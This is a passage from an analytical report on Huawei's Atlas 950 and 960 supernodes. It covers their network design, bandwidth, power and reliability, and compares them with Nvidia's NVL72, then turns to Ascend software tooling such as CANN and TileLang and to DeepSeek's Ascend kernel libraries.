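A message's path through the full Atlas 950 depends on how far away the receiving chip is. In Liao and colleagues' design, a rack has eight boards with eight accelerators each. Every chip is linked directly to the other seven on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. A message reaches any of these 14 neighbours in one hop and any other chip in the rack in two, forwarded by a neighbour that is linked to the receiver. This arrangement uses 448 links, while linking all 64 chips directly to each other would take 2,016.

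Sixteen racks, arranged in a four-by-four grid, form a group of 1,024 chips. Each rack links directly to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. A message to one of these six racks passes through a small switch in its own rack and a similar switch in the destination rack. A message to any of the other nine racks goes through a rack in between or through larger switches.

Those larger switches connect eight groups into the full machine of 8,192 chips. Liao and colleagues chose switches at this level, rather than continuing the direct links, so that a cloud operator can divide the machine freely among customers.

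The design splits traffic over several paths, including longer ones, because congestion often makes the shortest path slower. Liao and colleagues call this All-Path Routing. The sending chip can write the route into the message's header, and the chips and switches along the way follow it.

### Why 1 TB/s isn't comparable with Nvidia's 0.9

Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of network speed for each Ascend 950, which is 1 TB/s each way. A GPU in an NVL72 with B300s gets 0.9 TB/s each way. The two figures measure different things. Nvidia's is the speed at which a GPU can send data to any other GPU in the rack, even when all 72 are sending. Huawei's is the speed at which a chip can put data into the network, and how fast the data arrives depends on where it is going and what else is using the same links.

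The *UB-Mesh* paper gives enough detail to estimate the difference. Each accelerator has 72 lanes, the smallest units of link capacity. By default, 16 of them carry traffic between racks, which leaves up to 56 for traffic within the chip's own rack. The 64 chips in a rack therefore have 1,024 lanes to the outside. Each of the six neighbouring racks gets 128 of these, or 768 in total, which leaves at most 256, or four per chip, for the switches that lead to other groups.

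| Where the data is going | Lanes per chip | Speed per chip, if 72 lanes carry 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 56 | about 780 GB/s |
| Another rack in the same group of 1,024 | 12 | about 170 GB/s |
| Another group | 4 | about 55 GB/s |

These averages apply when all the chips are sending at once and the traffic is spread evenly. Chips get less bandwidth when traffic is uneven. If all 64 chips in a rack sent data to one neighbouring rack over the direct link alone, each would get only about 28 GB/s. Routing some of the data through other racks would help if those racks had spare capacity.

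Engineers usually summarize this with bisection bandwidth, the speed at which one half of a machine can send data to the other half across the narrowest cut. A non-blocking network of 8,192 chips with 1 TB/s each would have a bisection bandwidth of about 4,100 TB/s. With 55 GB/s per chip between groups, it would be around 230 TB/s, about an eighteenth as much. Huawei's own total of 16.3 PB/s is the network speed of one chip, counting both directions, multiplied by 8,192.

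The product may divide its lanes differently from the paper's design. Liao and colleagues joined the racks of a group with copper cables, while the Atlas 950 uses optical links between all its cabinets. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) also mentions optical switches, which Liao and colleagues' design doesn't have. But the number of optical modules suggests that the proportions are similar. 智东西 counts just over 4,000 in the 1,024-chip system, or about four per chip. If each carries 800 gigabits a second and each link needs one at both ends, the links between racks provide roughly 200 GB/s per chip, compared with 220 GB/s from the lane counts above. The bisection bandwidth and the speed between pairs of chips at various distances would settle the matter, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither.

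Nvidia's bandwidth also drops steeply, but when data leaves an NVL72 rack. Each GPU then gets about 100 GB/s, a ninth of its speed inside the rack. A job that needs several hundred chips may well have more bandwidth between racks on the Atlas 950. The Ascend chips are also slower, so each needs less data to run at full speed. Nvidia's advantage is that a single rack has as much computing power as several hundred Ascend chips, and many jobs never have to leave it.

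### The totals

The Atlas 950's 8,192 chips provide 2 PFLOPS each at FP4, for a total of 16.4 EFLOPS. An Nvidia B300 provides 13.5 PFLOPS, so about 1,214 of them would match the Atlas on paper. Seventeen racks of 72 GPUs would hold slightly more than that.

| | Atlas 950, as announced | 17 NVL72 racks with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8,192 | 1,224 |
| FP4 arithmetic | 16.4 EFLOPS | 16.5 EFLOPS |
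| FP8 arithmetic | 8.2 EFLOPS | 5.5 EFLOPS |
| Accelerator memory | 1,152 TB | about 350 TB |
| Memory speed | 33 PB/s | 9.8 PB/s |
| Cabinets | 128 for computing, 32 for communication | 17 |
| Largest group on the fastest network | 8,192 | 72 |

The FP4 comparison is the least favourable for Huawei, but the Atlas still has over three times the memory and memory speed of the 17 racks. It would take 57 racks to match its memory speed. This advantage could matter a great deal for decode.

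At the weaker specifications Huawei lists, 128 cabinets would provide 14.6 EFLOPS, equal to 15 Nvidia racks, and 786 TB of memory. The 1,024-chip system has an eighth of that total, so at FP4 it roughly equals two NVL72 racks.

Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, a rack that Nvidia had planned for late 2026 and has since renamed NVL72. His comparison left out the number of cabinets. The Atlas needs 160 of them and 1,000 square metres of floor, so one Nvidia rack would have about as much computing power as 24 Huawei cabinets.

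Xu's keynote gave no power figure for the Atlas 950. 智东西 puts the consumption of a single chip module at 950 watts, which comes to nearly 1 megawatt for 1,024 modules and 7.8 megawatts for 8,192, before counting the processors, switches and cooling. An NVL72 rack with B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts in total, so the 17 racks needed to match the Atlas's FP4 arithmetic draw about 2.4 megawatts. The Atlas therefore uses more than three times as much power. That might matter less to a buyer who has plenty of cheap electricity and cannot legally buy B300s.

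### Which workloads gain from a large domain

A hierarchical network works well if most traffic is local, and Liao and colleagues designed theirs around measurements suggesting that it is. They analysed the training traffic of one of Huawei's models, a mixture of experts with two trillion parameters. About 53% came from tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and then combine their partial results. Tensor parallelism usually runs on 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, which fit in a single rack. Another 44% of the traffic came from sequence parallelism, in which the chips divide a long text among themselves. Traffic between experts made up only 1.5%.

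They then simulated training on 8,192 chips. The mesh inside the racks reached 93% to 96% of the speed of a non-blocking network. For a two-trillion-parameter model, the direct links between racks slowed training by less than another 1%. In exchange, the design needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. The simulator was Huawei's own, though its engineers had calibrated it against prototype hardware.

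The models in this simulation had at most 32 experts. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 per layer, so the experts would probably account for a much larger share of its traffic, and more of that traffic would have to travel far. Liao and colleagues argue that their network can handle such models efficiently, but they did not test any, so the case for the hierarchy is weakest for the kind of model that DeepSeek builds.

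A rough calculation suggests that the supernode could still work for inference. If a chip decodes 32 tokens at a time with V3, it sends about 7 KB per token to each of eight experts in each of the model's 58 expert layers, or 1.8 MB per layer, and the results come back. If all the experts were in the same rack, this traffic would add about 0.3 milliseconds to each decoding step. Spreading the experts over a group of 1,024 chips would add 1.3 milliseconds, and spreading them across groups would add nearly 4. The first two delays are easy to accept in exchange for the extra memory and computing power, but 4 milliseconds would be a problem for an operator aiming for the 10 milliseconds per token that Huawei advertises.

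Spreading the experts widely also has a benefit that the calculation leaves out. Each chip holds fewer experts, which frees memory for more users' KV caches, and each expert receives tokens from all those users. Epoch AI considers this the best workload for Huawei's large machines, as long as the software keeps the heaviest traffic local.

Tensor parallelism would work poorly across racks. In Liao and colleagues' model, it produced 1,775 GB of traffic, compared with 51 GB for the experts. A chip would need a little over 2 seconds to send that much inside its rack, but 32 seconds to send it to another group. Jobs that fit in one rack gain nothing from the other 127. Data parallelism doesn't gain much either. Each set of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the copies combine their adjustments only at the end of each step. This produces so little traffic that an ordinary network between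 machines is usually good enough.

Huawei claims large gains in utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that does useful work, for training on 100,000 chips. One executive said that UnifiedBus raises utilization from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. In a Huawei simulation, supernodes of about 4,000 chips reach 2.75 times the utilization of eight-chip servers. 林 (2026) points out in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程* that nobody outside the company has verified the simulated figure.

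The two claims don't fit together very well. Huawei says communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of this size. If the share were 43%, removing all of it would make training 1.75 times as fast, which matches the improvement from 20% to 35%. For training to become 2.75 times as fast from this alone, communication would have to take up at least 64% of the time. The simulation may include other improvements or a worse starting point, but the smaller claim seems more believable.

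### Failures, optics and cooling

A large machine fails often even if its parts are reliable. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a link failure about every 26 minutes. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a machine of 8,192 chips would stop about four times a day.

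Optical links are the main worry in the network. Liao and colleagues estimated that a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would have 633 failures a year, 574 of them in its optical cables. Their own design would have 89, mainly because it uses copper nearly everywhere. The average time between failures would rise from 14 hours to 98, and if each repair took 75 minutes, the network would be available 98.8% of the time instead of 91.6%.

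But these estimates don't apply directly to the Atlas 950, which has no copper between its cabinets. Xu explained that copper can connect two cabinets at most, and that existing optical links had enough range but weren't reliable enough. He said that Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable, partly by redesigning the modules and partly by detecting faults and switching to another path within hundreds of nanoseconds, too quickly for the software to detect. If this is right, the 574 optical failures would fall to about six and the choice of fibre would hardly matter. But that is a very large improvement to take on trust, and Huawei has an incentive to overstate it. Published failure records from a few of the installed systems would be much better evidence.

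Liao and colleagues also plan for chip failures by putting a 65th accelerator in each rack as a spare. When one of the other 64 breaks, the management software redirects its links to the spare through a switch. This adds a hop to some messages, but training can continue on 64 accelerators. 陶's description of the Atlas 950's cabinet mentions 64 accelerators and 16 main processors, but no spare.

The 64 accelerators in each cabinet run at 950 watts apiece and together produce over 60 kilowatts of heat, too much for ordinary air cooling. Huawei runs liquid through metal plates on the chips, and 智东西 reports that one plate can carry away 2,000 watts. Liquid also cools the optical modules, which tend to fail sooner when hot. Inside the cabinet, the computing boards plug into the switch boards at right angles, so they need no cables between them. Huawei says this removes more than 6,000 cables from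 each cabinet, along with many connections that could come loose or age. For customers without liquid cooling, it sells the Atlas 850E, an air-cooled supernode with 32 to 768 chips.

### What exists as of December 2026

Xu originally promised the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 for the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei launched it internationally in early 2026 at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The company's press release, published by AAP as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026), still described a system of up to 8,192 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* repeated the plan for 160 cabinets.

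Huawei first publicly displayed a working-size machine in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. It had 16 computing cabinets and 1,024 chips, one of the eight groups in the full design. Huawei planned to demonstrate the same configuration at a conference in Jinan in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), although the headline gives the chip count of the full design.

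The product that went on sale in September also has 1,024 chips. 智东西 called it the world's largest supernode in commercial use, which suggests Huawei had not yet delivered a bigger one. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*, says more than 1,000 Ascend 950 supernodes are in use. This is almost certainly a mistake, since other accounts of the same speech give that number for the older 910C systems. DeepSeek reportedly runs a version with 128 chips, the capacity of two Atlas 950 cabinets.

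There is no public evidence that any customer has a full 8,192-chip system in service. An undisclosed installation is possible, but Huawei would have good reason to advertise one. There is also no public evidence that the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, a group of 64 full supernodes that Xu promised for the same quarter, is in service. It would need 524,288 DTs, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 in all of 2026.

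The smaller size may be a reasonable choice. A system of 1,024 chips doesn't need the layer of switches between groups, which has the lowest bandwidth in the design. It also costs an eighth as much and probably suits more customers.

### The Atlas 960 got smaller

In September 2025, Xu also announced a successor, the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets and 30 EFLOPS at FP8. When Huawei presented it in detail a year later, the maximum was 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still gave 15,488 chips on the day of the presentation, but 杨, 陈 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) give 4,096.

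| Atlas 960 | Announced in 2025 | Presented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| FP8 arithmetic | 30 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 4,460 TB | about 1,000 TB |
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | about 250 GB |

The new plan has about a quarter of the old one's chips and computing power. Its 8 EFLOPS match what Huawei had promised for the full Atlas 950. Chen describes the Atlas 960 as four times the size of its predecessor, which is only true when it is compared with the 1,024-chip version of the Atlas 950.

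杨's account of the presentation gives no reason for the change. Huawei may have decided to build a better network for fewer chips. The Atlas 960 uses a new optical component called Hi-ONE, which sits close to the chip. With ordinary optical modules, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board to a socket at the edge before it becomes light, and it weakens along the way, more so at higher speeds. Hi-ONE shortens that path, and one unit does the work of nine modules.

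Huawei says that 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace the 48,000 modules the Atlas 960 would otherwise need, and save more than 550 kilowatts. (TechNode reports 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits the nine-to-one ratio much better.) Using 48,000 modules would have meant nearly 12 per chip, compared with about four in the 1,024-chip Atlas 950. If the modules are equally fast, the Atlas 960 has about three times as much optical bandwidth per chip, so distance should matter less. Scarce chips or a lack of customers for a 15,488-chip machine could also explain the smaller size, and no public information rules out either.

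凤凰网科技's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：公司AI战略核心是算力，坚持硬件变现* (2026) says the air-cooled version will be released in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the third, while 董 puts each a quarter later. On either schedule, the first version would come out before the fourth quarter of 2027, the date Xu gave for the original. For customers who want more than 4,096 chips, Huawei plans to link these supernodes into clusters of up to 512,000 chips, and eventually a million.

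## Programming tools for Ascend chips

How close a model gets to a supernode's peak speed depends largely on its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. According to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, a chip may deliver only 20% of its theoretical performance with poor kernels and more than 95% with good ones. If that's right, a lab with poor kernels would gain more from rewriting them than from buying chips that are twice as fast.

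### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

To multiply two matrices in PyTorch, a researcher writes `C = A @ B`. If the matrices are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, PyTorch passes the job to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. The library has many kernels for this operation and picks one that suits the size and number format of the matrices. Nvidia's engineers write these kernels in CUDA's version of C++. A compiler translates them into PTX, an instruction set that stays mostly the same from one GPU generation to the next, and then into the machine code of a particular GPU. The server's main processor launches the finished kernel, and the GPU spreads the work over its cores.

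Huawei's CANN has a similar sequence of steps. An adapter called torch_npu adds Ascend chips to PyTorch, and the researcher puts the matrices on a device named "npu" instead of "cuda". The adapter then calls a multiplication routine from CANN's library. Huawei's engineers write the library's kernels in Ascend C, another version of C++, and Huawei's compiler turns them into machine code for the chip. When the kernel runs, it copies pieces of the matrices from main memory into small buffers beside a Cube core, which multiplies them.

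| Step | Nvidia | Ascend | What happens to code written for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch line | Device "cuda" | Device "npu" | Usually works once the device name is changed |
| Library | cuBLAS for matrices, NCCL for communication | CANN's operator library, HCCL for communication | Direct calls fail, and engineers have to replace them |
| Kernel source | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Doesn't compile |
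| Compiled kernel | PTX and GPU machine code | Ascend machine code | Doesn't run |
| Matrix instructions | WGMMA on the H100, TCGEN05 on the B200 | Cube core instructions | Have no direct equivalent |

Ordinary matrix multiplication is rarely a problem on Ascend, because every chipmaker writes that kernel first. Kernels that a lab has written itself are harder to move. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, a library of fast matrix multiplications, needs the CUDA Toolkit, Nvidia's CUTLASS kernel templates and an Nvidia GPU from one of two recent generations. It reaches up to 1,550 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) on an H800, or about 78% of the chip's FP8 peak. Much of that speed comes from fitting the code closely to Nvidia's hardware, and Ascend can't use those optimizations.

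A missing kernel doesn't always stop a program. PyTorch can often build an unusual operation out of simpler ones, which gives the right answer but takes longer because the chip writes every intermediate result to memory and reads it back. Shan and colleagues measured how severe the slowdown can be when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran the model on Nvidia's GPUs immediately. On AMD's MI355X, each user got only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month, almost entirely by replacing operations built from simpler ones with dedicated kernels. Although this example involves AMD's chips rather than Huawei's, it shows how much speed a capable chip can lose without the right kernels and how quickly a good team can recover it.

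Software that gives wrong answers is worse than software that runs slowly, because the problem is harder to notice. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel that only worked for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected the larger size, and for more than a week the software ran V4 Pro without crashing but produced invalid output. Shan and colleagues fixed the bug themselves. If this can happen on Nvidia's own chips, a lab that moves its whole codebase to Ascend should expect similar bugs. 雷峰网 warns that a small mistake in replacing NCCL with HCCL can silently ruin an entire training run.

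### How TileLang divides the work

TileLang is an open-source language intended to let a lab that supports two kinds of chip write each kernel only once. A team at Peking University led its development and published the code in January 2025, according to 东方财富网's *对标英伟达平台，DeepSeek开源华为昇腾全套基础设施组件* (2026). DeepSeek later adopted it for its models.

The language is named after tiles, rectangular blocks of a matrix that fit in the fast storage beside a chip's arithmetic units. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each of the 16.8 million results depends on one row of A and one column of B, or 8,192 numbers. If the chip fetched these from memory for every result, it would read 275 GB. That would take 69 milliseconds at the Ascend 950DT's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, while the arithmetic takes about 0.27 milliseconds.

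With tiling, a core computes a block of 128 × 128 results together. It fetches 128 rows and 128 columns and uses each number 128 times. Memory traffic falls to 2.1 GB, which takes 0.54 milliseconds to move. This is still twice as long as the arithmetic takes, but the cores share a cache, which can supply many of the rows and columns that several cores need.

In TileLang, the main part of such a kernel looks roughly like this:

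```python
with T.Kernel(32, 32) as (col, row):
    a = T.alloc_shared((128, 64), "float16")
    b = T.alloc_shared((64, 128), "float16")
    c = T.alloc_fragment((128, 128), "float32")
    T.clear(c)
    for k in T.Pipelined(64, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(A[row * 128, k * 64], a)
        T.copy(B[k * 64, col * 128], b)
        T.gemm(a, b, c)
    T.copy(c, C[row * 128, col * 128])
```

The top line divides the result into a 32 × 32 grid of tiles, and the lines below describe the work for one tile. A strip of 128 full rows would take 1 MB, too much for the fastest storage, so the loop works through it in 64 slices. In each round it copies a 16 KB slice of A and another of B, multiplies them and adds the products to the running totals in `c`. The setting `num_stages=3` lets the chip copy the next slices while it multiplies the current ones. A Cube core needs 256 clock cycles for each round,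 so the next slices should arrive within that time.

Once the programmer has specified how to divide the data, where to put it and when to move it, the compiler generates the code for the chip. For an Nvidia GPU, it divides the copying among threads and turns `T.gemm` into the matrix instructions of that GPU generation. For Ascend, it produces Ascend C code that moves data through the chip's buffers and runs the Cube cores once their data has arrived. TileLang is built on Apache TVM, an existing open-source compiler. Its developers kept the parts that depend on the chip separate from the parts that load and launch programs, so engineers only have to add the chip-specific parts to support a new chip. 雷峰网 says a matrix multiplication takes a little over 30 lines in TileLang, compared with more than 500 in conventional CUDA.

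OpenAI's Triton is the best known of the other languages that work with tiles. It leaves more decisions about memory and timing to the compiler, which makes it easy to write but gives the programmer fewer ways to correct bad decisions. That is probably a bigger drawback on Ascend, where compilers are newer and moving data between buffers takes more care.

TileLang still needs Huawei's CANN software to run on Ascend chips. The installation steps in tile-ai's *tilelang-ascend*, the project page for an Ascend version, use the CANN toolkit. AscendNPU-IR's *TileLang Integration* documents another route, through the intermediate code of Huawei's compiler, that also requires the toolkit. DeepSeek can therefore use TileLang to reduce its dependence on CUDA, but it still needs CANN when it uses Ascend chips.

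### What still needs tuning for each chip

One set of code may run correctly on every chip, as 雷峰网 says, but the fastest settings differ from chip to chip. In the example above, tiles of 256 × 256 would halve the memory traffic again, to about 1.1 GB, but there would be only 256 of them. A chip with 36 Cube cores would need eight rounds to process them, the same as a chip with 32 cores, so the four extra cores wouldn't save any time. With 128 × 128 tiles, the 36-core chip would need 29 rounds, each a quarter as long, which equals 7.25 of the longer rounds. The best tile size also depends on whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed.

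The number of pipeline stages depends on how much room the buffers have. Many kernels also have to divide their work between Cube and Vector cores, a choice that doesn't exist in the same form on a GPU. An automatic search can try many tile sizes and stage counts, but an engineer usually has to decide how to split an operation.

Results from other chips are mixed. In the TileLang project's own benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, which 雷峰网 cites, TileLang was faster than Triton and matched cuBLAS. On AMD's MI355X, engineers first used TileLang for V4's attention kernel and then switched to Triton, according to Shan and colleagues.

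DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. Under that wording, the two versions of a kernel could be separate code, but rewriting 30 lines for a second chip is much less work than rewriting 500.

### The release of 30 September 2026

DeepSeek's move to TileLang took about a year. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp with kernels in both TileLang and CUDA and urged researchers to use the TileLang ones for prototyping, Tom's Hardware reported. By V4, most of the kernels DeepSeek used in training were written in TileLang. Its use of TileLang doesn't mean that it trained V4 on Ascend, because DeepSeek says it first proved the approach on Nvidia's hardware.

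On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of TileLang and five libraries, each of which has an Nvidia counterpart. 东方财富网 reports that the interfaces match, so a program that calls one of these libraries should need few changes to run on the other chip. DeepSeek said the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests.

**DeepGEMM-Ascend** multiplies matrices. This is harder in a mixture-of-experts model because each expert receives a different number of tokens, and launching a separate kernel for each expert wastes time. Shan and colleagues report that on Nvidia's B300, a DeepGEMM kernel that handles many experts together helped triple V4's speed in less than a week. The same approach should also help on an Ascend chip, though perhaps not by the same amount.

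**DeepEP-Ascend** moves tokens between experts on different chips. DeepSeek's *DeepEP*, the Nvidia version, has two main operations. Dispatch sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, and combine brings the results back and adds them up. *DeepEP* is designed to use as few of the GPU's cores as possible, since cores that move data aren't available for arithmetic. The Ascend 950 has a separate communication engine, which should make it easier to keep its cores free.

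DeepSeek updated the library in late November. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that the library then reached 90% to 95% of the hardware's bandwidth limit with 8 to 32 chips. That is a good result, but 32 chips fill only half a cabinet of the Atlas 950, where the links are fastest. DeepSeek's own supernode has 128 chips, and communication over longer distances could be less efficient. The percentage also doesn't measure the speed of the links, so a library that uses 95% of a slow link may still deliver less data than one that uses 70% of a fast link.

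**FlashMLA** computes attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text. It specializes in sparse attention, in which the model uses only a selection of earlier tokens. This saves a lot of computation on long texts, but the selected tokens are scattered through memory, so the chip can't read them as one long block. Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend inference in mind.

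**TileKernels** (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains many of the smaller operations between the large ones, including kernels for choosing experts, converting numbers to FP8 and FP4, transposing matrices and handling the connections between V4's layers. It also includes plain PyTorch versions, which are slow but let engineers check that a fast kernel gives the right answer. The Chinese chipmaker MetaX has made its own port of the library, so DeepSeek's work is already useful to at least one of Huawei's competitors.

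**DeepSelect** picks out data efficiently, but DeepSeek's announcement gives few other details. It probably chooses the highest-scoring items from a long list, which is how sparse attention decides which earlier tokens to read. This step can be slow, and 雷峰网 cites TileLang benchmarks in which an optimized kernel for it was 2 to 20 times as fast as PyTorch's own.

DeepSeek said Huawei's team supported the work without reservation, and that the two companies jointly optimized computation and communication for the 128-chip supernode. It didn't say who wrote which parts. Huawei clearly supplied the chips, the compiler and the Ascend C language. Its engineers could also explain hardware behaviour that an outsider would have to discover by experiment, and that help may be the hardest for other labs to get.

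### What 98.5% of peak means

The most impressive result from the Ascend libraries is for FlashMLA. DeepSeek reported on GitHub that the library's sparse attention kernel reached 98.5% of the hardware's peak in prefill in its own tests, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). The Nvidia figures in the table come from the same library, as 赵 reports. Their percentages assume Nvidia's rating of about 2,250 TFLOPS for the B200 with 16-bit numbers.

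| Sparse attention | Ascend 950, September | Ascend 950, November | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 410 TFLOPS (95%) | 425 TFLOPS (98.5%) | 1,350 TFLOPS (about 60%) |
| Decode | 360 TFLOPS (83%) | 372 TFLOPS (86.1%) | 1,024 TFLOPS (about 46%) |

DeepSeek's percentages imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, which would fit a chip with 32 working Cube cores at 1.65 billion cycles a second. A full Ascend 950 is advertised at 500 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. The prefill kernel therefore reaches 98.5% of DeepSeek's peak but only 85% of the advertised speed. DeepSeek's choice of peak is reasonable, since an engineer can only use the cores that a chip has, but a buyer who applies the 98.5% to the advertised speed will overestimate the kernel's performance.

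The kernel also doesn't benefit from the chip's faster FP8 and FP4 arithmetic. In decode, the cache holds numbers in those smaller formats, which the chip converts to 16 bits before a Cube core can use them. 东方财富网 explains that this conversion can't always keep up with the Cube cores. That is one reason decode reaches a lower percentage than prefill.

The B200 is still about three times as fast at both tasks. But on paper its 16-bit arithmetic is more than five times as fast, so Huawei's chip does better here than its specifications suggest. This is partly due to DeepSeek's engineers and probably also to the balance between the chips' matrix units and their other hardware. Attention involves exponentials and other steps that the matrix units can't do, so very fast matrix units spend more of their time idle while those steps finish. A high percentage of peak speed can therefore mean excellent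 software or just a slower chip that is easier to keep busy.

One kernel is also only part of a model. If attention takes 30% of the time for a request, improving its kernel from 95% to 98.5% makes the whole request about 1% faster. The same November update included a kernel that combines attention with several small steps before and after it. Run separately, each step would write its results to memory for the next one to read. Avoiding those reads and writes could easily save more time than speeding up an attention kernel that is already at 95%.

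### Huawei opens CANN

Huawei's other response to CUDA is to let outsiders see and change its software. In a September 2025 keynote, Xu promised to open-source most of CANN for the existing chips by the end of that year. He promised only open interfaces for the compiler and its virtual instruction set. An engineer can now read an Ascend kernel to see why it fails, and can adapt it, but may still have to wait for Huawei to fix a fault in the compiler.

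Some of the public code serves the same purpose for Ascend chips as Nvidia's libraries do for its GPUs. CATLASS provides templates for matrix multiplication, much like Nvidia's CUTLASS. In April 2026, its developers added examples for the Ascend 950, including attention and multiplication with low-precision numbers. A lab can start from one of these examples instead of writing a kernel from scratch.

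For PyTorch users, Huawei also supports automatic compilation, in which software merges several lines of a model's code into fewer kernels. An example in CANN's repository applies this to V4 Flash, a smaller version of V4. One operation took 30 microseconds before compilation. Afterwards it took 7.5 if the exact size of the data was known in advance, and 10 if the size could vary. Models repeat such operations in every layer, so saving 22.5 microseconds per layer would take 1.35 milliseconds off each decoding step in a 60-layer model. For comparison, Huawei advertises 10 milliseconds for an entire token.

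Huawei also maintains a version of Triton for Ascend, which matters because many labs outside DeepSeek already write their kernels in Triton. According to 雷峰网, Triton's native support for Ascend is still weak and adapting it is expensive.

vLLM shows how far ready-made support has come, and what remains awkward. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model on Ascend, starts the service with the same `vllm serve` command that Nvidia users know. Before that, the operator sets nearly 20 environment variables on each server, many of them specific to Ascend. The operator also turns on ACL graphs, which record a long series of kernel launches so that the chip can replay them without waiting for the main processor each time. The option is still called `cudagraph_mode`. The guide's instructions are for servers with chips older than the Ascend 950. Behind the familiar command, engineers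 had to add 14 custom operators to vLLM's Ascend adapter for V4's attention, experts and layer connections.

Ascend is still not a drop-in replacement for an Nvidia GPU, but buyers seem to have noticed progress. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report in which three unnamed people said that Chinese technology firms planned to use the 950PR more widely, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. The chip's support for SIMT, the thread-based programming style CUDA uses, probably explains some of that compatibility.

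### Is Huawei's software mature?

Epoch AI calls CANN "far less mature" than CUDA, so it expects Huawei's chips to achieve less of their theoretical speed. Shan and Patel, by contrast, describe the Huawei ecosystem as "already mature and well developed". The two judgements mostly concern different users.

Epoch AI is estimating how much useful computing Huawei's whole output provides compared with Nvidia's, so the typical customer's results matter more than the best customer's. The developers' complaints it reports, about bugs, poor documentation and instability, are good evidence that CANN is hard to use. They are weaker evidence about the Ascend 950, because developers had far more experience with Huawei's earlier chips. Epoch AI's argument holds even if CANN is only moderately worse than Nvidia's software. For example, if Nvidia's customers get 50% of their chips' peak performance and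 Huawei's get 35%, Huawei's useful computing relative to Nvidia's is 30% lower than a comparison of specifications suggests.

Shan and Patel look at both the tools and what DeepSeek has built with them. They ran their own tests on a 950PR, and their firm had earlier analysed how V4 runs on the 950DT. Their evidence shows that a very strong team can get excellent performance from the chips. But DeepSeek had help from Huawei's engineers, wrote many of the missing pieces itself and could adjust its models to suit the hardware. Few other labs have all three advantages. For a lab with an unusual model and no direct access to Huawei, Epoch AI's view is probably the better guide.

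A fair test would run many new models from different labs on Ascend on the day each is released, without special help from Huawei, and compare their speed and errors with those on Nvidia's chips. Shan and colleagues are preparing a public dashboard that will track software testing across chipmakers, including Huawei. It should at least show how thoroughly developers test the major open-source tools on Ascend.

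DeepSeek's work could still narrow the gap for other labs. Once it publishes a fast kernel or reports a compiler bug, they don't have to write that kernel or track down that bug themselves. As more labs find Ascend usable, they run into other bugs, which Huawei can fix. DeepSeek can also tell Huawei which operations future models will need, early enough to influence chip design.

It is hard to say how quickly this could work. AMD's hundredfold improvement on V4 took less than a month, but the software barely ran at the start. FlashMLA on Ascend improved by only 3% to 4% between September and November because it was already near the limit. The larger gains should come from operations that nobody has tuned yet, most of which are in models that DeepSeek didn't make. A lab whose models use a different kind of attention can't use FlashMLA, but it can write its own version in TileLang. If many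 labs do this, it will probably help Huawei more than speeding up DeepSeek's kernels by another few percent.

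## Serving DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

Besides fast kernels, a service needs a program that chooses which requests the chips process together, finds earlier results it can reuse, and keeps dozens of chips busy without making any user wait too long. DeepSeek's is called DeepInfer. The production code that DeepSeek uses on Ascend chips has been public since 1 December 2026, and DeepSeek has published some figures from its live service on those chips.

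### From R1 to V4.1 Flash

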